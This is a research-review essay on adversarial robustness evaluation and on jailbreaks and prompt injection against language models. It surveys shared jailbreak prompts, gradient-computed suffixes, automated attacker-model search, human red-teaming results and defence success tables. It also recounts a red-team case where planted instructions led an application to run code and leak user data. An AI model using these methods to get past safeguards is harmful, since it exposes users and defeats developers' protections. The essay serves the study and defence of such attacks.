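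Research on defences supports this caution. Many proposed defences seemed to work because they made the gradient useless to the attack the researchers tried. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Athalye and others showed that an attacker who knows about such a defence can easily get around it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later studies found less robust than first reported. Keeping Magika's production model private also gave weak protection, because attackers could train surrogate models.

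However, limiting access is different from relying on secrecy. Even if a spammer knows exactly how many messages a provider accepts from a new account and how quickly it closes suspicious accounts, he still has to get more accounts. Similarly, if the secret key in Google's revised version of Magika is stolen, its owner can replace it, though the model would probably need retraining to match.

Eykholt and colleagues think researchers have neglected this difference. Trial-and-error attacks send many unusual queries, which a defender can notice. Eykholt and colleagues report that simple detection methods can stop existing attacks of this kind before they start, though not in every application. But attackers can get around a query limit by buying more accounts, which makes the attack more expensive, or by preparing the attack on a surrogate model, which the limit doesn't affect.

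It seems reasonable, then, to test a model against an attacker who knows everything about it, to see what would happen after a leak. It also seems reasonable to test the whole system against an attacker who has to get past the system's limits, since that is a better guide to current risk.

### What a worst-case test can bound

Researchers also defend strong attackers on mathematical grounds. Suppose a team tests a model against every change in a set $S$, and a weaker attacker can make only the changes in a smaller set $W$ that lies inside $S$. Then

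$$\max_{\delta \in W} L(f(x+\delta),\,y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$$

because the strong attacker could copy anything the weak one does. If the model withstands the strong attacker, nobody has to guess which weaker ones will turn up. Apruzzese and colleagues cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and others, as one of several works that call for worst-case evaluations.

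*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* applies this reasoning to network intrusion detection. Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy tested about 2,200 neural network configurations against an attacker who could compute gradients on the target and change its input features directly. They call this attacker highly unrealistic but argue that a model that withstands such attacks should do at least as well against real intruders. Networks with fewer layers and fewer input features were the most robust, and a simple network did better than deeper ones trained on adversarial examples.

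The inequality is correct, but it helps only under two conditions. One is that the test finds the worst change in $S$. For neural networks this is generally too hard to compute exactly, so researchers run a search and report how often it fails. A better search may succeed where theirs didn't, as happened with the 18 defences. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if a model seems more robust against an attacker who knows more, the search probably missed the worst change, because that attacker could have ignored the extra knowledge. ElShehaby and Matrawy used three closely related gradient methods, so another method might do better.

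The other condition is that the real attacker's changes lie inside $S$, which simple tricks can violate. Inverting the colours of a picture turns black pixels white, the largest change possible. Cropping and blurring can also change some pixels a great deal. A test that limits every pixel to a small change gives no guarantee about any of these, even if it finds the worst change within the limit. The uploader who inverts a picture is weak because he knows nothing about the model, but he can make changes that the strong attacker in the test isn't allowed to make.

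A robust model might still do better against simple tricks, even if nothing guarantees it. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a well-known defence by Madry and colleagues. Madry's team had trained the model to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many other researchers had tried to break it within that limit and failed.

Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and required only that a person could still read the digit. Their attack could change any pixel by any amount, except those within two steps of a bright pixel. The model's accuracy fell to zero. They also tried drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model or its training data. An attacker who kept drawing new lines needed a median of 6 queries to find one that caused an error.

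The random lines are the more relevant result because anyone could use such a simple trick. But Gilmer and colleagues give no figures for an undefended model, so the defence may have helped somewhat, though not enough. Digits are also much simpler than photographs or login pages, and neither attack used cropping or blurring. The experiment shows that robustness to small changes need not carry over to large and obvious ones, but it doesn't measure how much carries over in a modern image classifier.

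Other experiments suggest the same thing. Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial training gave much less protection when the attacker made changes twice as large as those in training, even though they were the same kind of change. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a malware classifier on nine packers, and it did much worse on malware in circulation, much of which may have used other packers. That study didn't involve adversarial training, but it shows how a model can learn to handle the disguises in its training data and fail on new ones.

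This suggests a more practical test, which Gilmer and colleagues also recommend. Researchers could list alterations that keep the content recognizable, train the model on some of them and test it on the others. Training often works well against the alterations it includes. For example, neural networks trained on distorted CAPTCHA text can read it better than people can. It is harder to know how a model will handle an alteration it has never seen. When Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer at a time out of training, the main problem was false alarms, which a test that measured only evasion would have missed.

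A model that passes a test with random lines may still be vulnerable to optimized attacks, because computed changes usually do more damage than random ones of the same size. But a model that fails the test will also fail against an attacker who chooses the lines carefully. It therefore makes sense to test a moderation service or phishing detector against simple alterations first.

Worst-case testing can also include larger perturbations. Apruzzese and colleagues cite the 2019 guide by Carlini and others for the point that attackers' changes don't always have to be imperceptible. A team could search for the worst combination of crop, blur and colour change, which would be much more informative for a content moderator than a test that limits the change to each pixel. In the discussion with Sophos, Battista Biggio agreed that the usual limits weren't very useful for malware, but thought that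 automated searches over realistic changes to a program could find blind spots even in complex products.

### Reasons other than security

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to researchers who study adversarial examples to understand how models work, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Gilmer and colleagues list several later papers that made no claim about security. Small perturbations are convenient for this kind of research because they almost certainly leave the correct label unchanged, so researchers can test a model on new inputs without labeling them by hand.

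According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors meant small perturbations as an easy-to-measure toy problem, and hoped that a solution would also help with other problems. The best solutions so far mostly train the model directly on the toy problem, and they don't seem to have helped much with other problems. Goodfellow still considered the work useful basic research that might benefit security later.

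Biggio defended his own malware research on similar grounds. He told Sophos his team wanted to show that models which learn from a file's raw bytes are much less secure than people assumed and don't learn what their designers expect. The team had never tried to get past a complete antivirus product, he said. Developers can use the team's finding before any criminal exploits it.

This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't justify calling every improvement on the toy problem a security improvement. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that researchers either present such work as a contribution to machine learning or name an attacker it would stop. They cite a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley as a good example of the second approach. Sculley and his colleagues had noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words, and they designed the filter to handle this. A determined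 attacker could still have found messages that got through, but the filter dealt with a trick spammers were using at the time.

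## Jailbreaks of language models: human prompts and automated search

Sculley and his colleagues could design a filter for misspelled words because spammers mailed the misspellings to everyone. Jailbreaks are almost as easy to collect. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Many people who write jailbreaks post them online, say which chatbot each one works on, and argue with other users about whether it still works. We therefore know more about how ordinary users attack chatbots than about how phishers attack detectors.

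### Prompts shared online

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The prompts date from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to December 2023. The team counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly relying on labels from the users who shared them.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only one, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that most of the people writing them were amateurs. But 28 accounts worked on jailbreaks for over 100 days. The busiest refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, and quickly extended them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

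Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and got 131 groups, of which only 11 had nine or more prompts. These larger groups mostly use ideas that need no knowledge of machine learning, such as asking the model to play a character without rules, claiming special permission or wrapping the request in fiction. They averaged 24 accounts and 208 days, while a smaller group typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The researchers suspect that users copy and vary the prompts that work, and that the others soon disappear. If so, the users were jointly running a slow search for effective prompts, even though each was only guessing or editing someone else's text.

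To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 larger groups and combined them with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's rules restricted. They asked each question five times and counted a success if the model gave a real answer. GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, partly because it seldom refused questions on some topics, such as political campaigning. With a jailbreak, the average rose to 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%.

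The best prompts also worked on other models. Users had written most of them for ChatGPT, but on each of four models from other companies, the most effective prompt succeeded between 91% and 97% of the time. One of those models, Dolly, answered 86% of the questions even without a jailbreak prompt. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

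OpenAI responded, and after an update in November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, much as spammers misspelled words to get past filters, the prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% back up to 85.7%.

This collection is good evidence that simple methods were common and effective, but weaker evidence that optimized ones were rare. The best-known algorithm for computing jailbreaks only appeared in July 2023, more than halfway through the period, and anyone with a valuable jailbreak has a reason to keep it private. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their prompts publicly, and those prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. The collection also doesn't show what people did with the answers. Some surely wanted help with a crime, while others were probably testing whether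 the chatbot would swear.

### Microsoft's red team

Professional testers have more skill than most Reddit users and can choose any method. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. One lesson is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods and sometimes better. They also observed that hand-written jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than computed ones.

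In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused illegal requests made in text but often complied when the instructions were in an image. Spammers once put their words in images because filters couldn't read text there. This model could read the image, but its safety training seems to have covered images less thoroughly than text.

In another operation, the testers learned which internal functions an application could call, then planted instructions that made it write and run code, and finally extracted private user data. They wrote all the inputs by hand. They could not have learned how the rest of the application worked from a gradient attack on the model alone.

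The testers were employees, so they could presumably have obtained more access to some products than an outsider, which makes their preference for simple methods more informative. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how often they tried gradient methods, or how often simple or gradient methods succeeded. They also rely partly on the phishing study by Apruzzese and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent support for the claim that attackers don't compute gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe that study's 100 pages as having evaded the detector, but the detector had marked them as uncertain and passed them to analysts.

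Microsoft had too many products for its red team to test entirely by hand, so the team built a tool called PyRIT to automate part of the work. The automated testing does not have to use gradients.

### Suffixes computed from gradients

Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known gradient attack on chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). An algorithm computes a suffix, a string of text that the attacker adds to the end of a request. The aim is a "universal" suffix that makes the model comply with many requests, so that the attacker has to compute it only once.

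An algorithm can't change a word slightly, so the gradient only indicates which replacements might help, and the program has to test them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the standard version of this search takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker who runs these queries on their own copy of a model uses computing time but doesn't alert anyone.

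The method needs the model's parameters, so Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on models whose parameters they had and then tried them on models they could only query. They reported "a notable degree of transfer". This mattered in 2023 because it suggested that an attacker could use a freely available model as a surrogate for a commercial chatbot, much as earlier researchers had done with image classifiers.

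The method has since become less prominent. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. They generally recommend attacks that work directly with text. Business Standard's *Explained*, from late 2026, still lists specially crafted strings as a kind of jailbreak, after role-play, disguised requests and conversations that gradually lead up to a forbidden topic.

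Gradient attacks are unreliable, but they can still work. When Nasr and colleagues tuned one to a defence called RPO, which adds protective text to the model's instructions, it succeeded on 96% of a standard set of harmful requests. Their best attack without the target's gradients reached 98%. This kind of gradient attack also worked against Gmail's file-type classifier, but the researchers in that case had an exact copy of the classifier. Outsiders don't have the parameters of the leading commercial chatbots, so a suffix developed on another model has to transfer to the chatbot and get past any filters the company has placed around it.

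### Language models that write prompts

An attacker can also have a language model write the jailbreak. A program sends the text to the target, rates the response and asks the attacker's model for a better attempt. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) gives an early example. It studied how 92 people of varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, then automated the process in a prototype.

On the earlier scale of six methods, this is automated search by queries, an optimized attack that doesn't need the target's gradient. The attacking model can also draw on what it learned in training about persuasion, fiction and computer security. The resulting prompts are usually ordinary prose, so an investigator who found one in a chatbot's logs might not be able to tell from the wording alone whether a person or a program had written it.

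Nasr and colleagues used two versions of automated search against most of the 12 published defences they tested. One kept a pool of attempts and had a model improve on them. The other also retrained the attacking model on its results. This second version does compute gradients, but only those of the attacker's own model, so anyone with enough computing power can calculate them. The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients would therefore be a poor guide to such an attack, whether or not it was literally true.

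Most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks got past their defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of those defences. Several of the defences address prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page so that a model working for another person will follow them. The next table compares a fixed, published attack with the automated search on agents that handle tasks such as email and travel bookings.

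| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marking which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard, a separate detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

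*Share of prompt injections that succeeded, from Nasr and colleagues.*

The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in about half to three-quarters of cases, though anyone who had tested the model only with the fixed attack would have concluded that it needed no defence. Across all the defences and models in this test, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, fewer than the thousands Lowd and Meek's spammer needed to find his good words.

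PIGuard held up best with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the detector, compared with 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's resistance to attacks may therefore come from blocking harmless content as well as attacks.

These tests favoured the attacker in some respects. The program received a detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and nobody closed its account after a failed attempt. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences were reliable, not how much computing power it would take to break them. Their success rates are therefore closer to worst-case results than to what a typical criminal would achieve. Automated scoring can also overstate success. Some attacks raised their score without achieving the goal, so the researchers checked the results by hand.

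### People and programs on the same defences

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human jailbreaks with automated ones. The human attackers were experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three red-teamers tried separately, for at most 30 minutes each, to get an answer through an ordinary chat window. The targets were four defended versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B.

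The team also ran six automated attacks, two of which used gradients, on three of these targets. People's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six attacks combined. On the fourth target, a closed system called Cygnet, people succeeded 70.4% of the time, while its developers had reported that no automated attack worked. Successful attempts took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence.

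However, the people could spread an attack over a whole conversation, while the programs had to succeed with a single message and ran on their default settings. About 92% of the people's successes took more than one message. Li and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. It shows that a defence can stop the usual automated attacks and still fail within minutes against a skilled person, but not that people are better than any program could be.

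Later results suggest that weak attack programs explain part of the gap. A year after this study, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including one from this study called circuit breaking. Their retrained attacking model succeeded against it on every request.

Expertise also mattered. Li and colleagues gave the red-teamers 43 biology questions for a model whose developers had altered it to remove hazardous knowledge. The red-teamers had no training in biosecurity, and they succeeded less often than against any other defence, even though they spent 240 hours on the task and could choose which questions to work on. Their success rate was still 25.6 points higher than that of the six programs combined.

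Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison between human attackers and automated search, using a prize contest for prompt injection that attracted more than 500 people. In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the search attacked the same model with the same defence. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This makes people look better than they were, because the search had only one run per scenario and up to several hundred people tried each one. As an illustration, if each of 200 contestants had just a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

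$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$$

Three people attempted all 29 scenarios, which allows a fairer comparison with the automated search. The best succeeded in about 75% of the scenarios, roughly two more than the search. The other two people did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help the search considerably, since its results varied a lot between runs and it usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

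So by late 2025, an automated search was about as good as a strong individual at this task, though a large crowd still did better. The contestants had less information than an insider would and didn't know which defences they faced. But unlike ordinary attackers, they were rewarded for refining an attack that already worked, because the organizers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge.

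### Expert hours

The number of hours a jailbreak takes may be more useful to a company than a success rate, because it better reflects the attacker's effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has published such figures. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

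The effort required varied widely between models, though. The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and similar misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known trick worked. The second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new attack. A novice would probably need far longer.

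This improvement doesn't extend to every model or request. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute thinks the developer's investment in safeguards matters much more than the model's capability.

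Experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder reported that the institute developed one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. According to OpenAI's own documentation, as summarized in the security vendor Penligent's blog post *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before the launch of the next model, GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. The post adds that OpenAI blocked the specific attacks. The six hours for GPT-5.5 can't be compared directly with the earlier seven, because the earlier figure was for biology rather than hacking.

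Some of the work in these hours is automated. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. They first asked in various ways. When the chatbot kept refusing, they ran their own algorithm, which sent thousands of automated prompts until the chatbot complied. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that it says produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

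This fits the rule that attackers use the easiest method that works. They don't need an algorithm to break a model when a published prompt can do it in 10 minutes. Once the published prompts stop working, an expert with a deadline has good reason to automate the search. However, the people known to have automated it against the strongest safeguards are testers, and a government institute with about 100 employees may be willing to spend much more on a jailbreak than a fraudster would.

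### Known tricks against current models

The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested what an attacker can achieve using only published methods. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the team collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combined them into new attacks. In July 2026, it ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking.

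| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks from random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Approximate cost of finding one | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

*Results from FAR.AI's press release.*

Randomly combining tricks is close to the blind change on the earlier scale, except that every trick was already known. It still jailbroke two of the four models. Expert guidance produced far more jailbreaks from half as many attempts, so expertise helped a great deal even when a program assembled the attacks. If each attack counted at most once, the success rate rose from about 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini.

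The zeros for the other two models, from 1,000 random combinations, suggest that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. They don't show whether a new technique would work. The UK testers did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 before its launch, but OpenAI blocked those particular attacks, so both results can be right. Known tricks had stopped working on the best-protected models, but experts could still succeed by inventing new ones, at least until the developer learned what they had done.

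However, an attacker who has only the known tricks can, as FAR.AI points out, take a refused request to another model. If he doesn't care which model answers, the relevant cost is the $58 for the weakest one, provided that model is capable enough for the task. A phisher can't choose which filter to face, because he has to get past whichever one protects his victim.

### What changes when the target uses language

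People who jailbreak chatbots resemble spammers in several ways. A chatbot replies within seconds, so they quickly learn whether a prompt worked. They can rely on experience instead of measurement and reuse what others have published. They also risk losing their accounts if they trigger too many alarms, since some companies try to detect and ban malicious users.

Language gives human attackers an advantage that images don't. Language models learned from text written by people, and most people can guess which excuses and stories might persuade a listener, just as the spammer could guess which words belong in an ordinary letter. An attacker also doesn't have to keep the change small. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times as long as ordinary shared prompts. When attackers can guess well and write that much, an algorithm that finds the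 best 20 tokens helps them less than it would under a strict limit.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which give an attacker everything a gradient attack requires, but the attacker can also change the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off any separate monitoring. Davies estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An attacker doesn't need to add a computed suffix to every request once the model no longer refuses anything, so the gradients of an open model are mainly useful for preparing attacks on closed ones.

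A spammer who has a copy of a mail provider's filter still has to get his messages past the one the provider runs. But someone who wants dangerous instructions can get them from an open model that has been altered to stop refusing, if the model is capable enough to produce them. The main remaining reason to jailbreak a model is therefore to get access to more capable closed models.

A spammer also needs many successes, because he earns money only if a large share of his messages arrive, whereas someone seeking dangerous information to plan an attack may need only one good answer. If a single attempt works with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. In the contest, some pairings of model and defence let through only about 0.4% of submissions. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 87%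 of the time. A safeguard that stops 99.6% of attempts therefore works very well against spam but gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

But an attacker often needs more than one answer. Suppose a hacking project needs the model's help with 20 steps, and a jailbreak works on each step 80% of the time. Without retries, the chance of getting through all 20 is about 1%. Retries would improve the odds, but each failure gives the company running the model another chance to notice. An answer can also be wrong or too technical for the person who asked. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its tests of whether a model complies don't measure this.

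The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating hacking-related jailbreaks in late 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system gives each jailbreak up to three points on each of four criteria: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that helps someone overload a website would score low on the first criterion, because criminals can already buy that service.

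The rating separates the difficulty of finding a jailbreak from the difficulty of using it, and doesn't depend on whether a person or an algorithm found it. For computed jailbreaks, the two difficulties can differ greatly. A suffix may take 256,000 queries to find, but once it is public, anyone can paste it into a chat window, just as anyone could append the game strings that got malware past Cylance.
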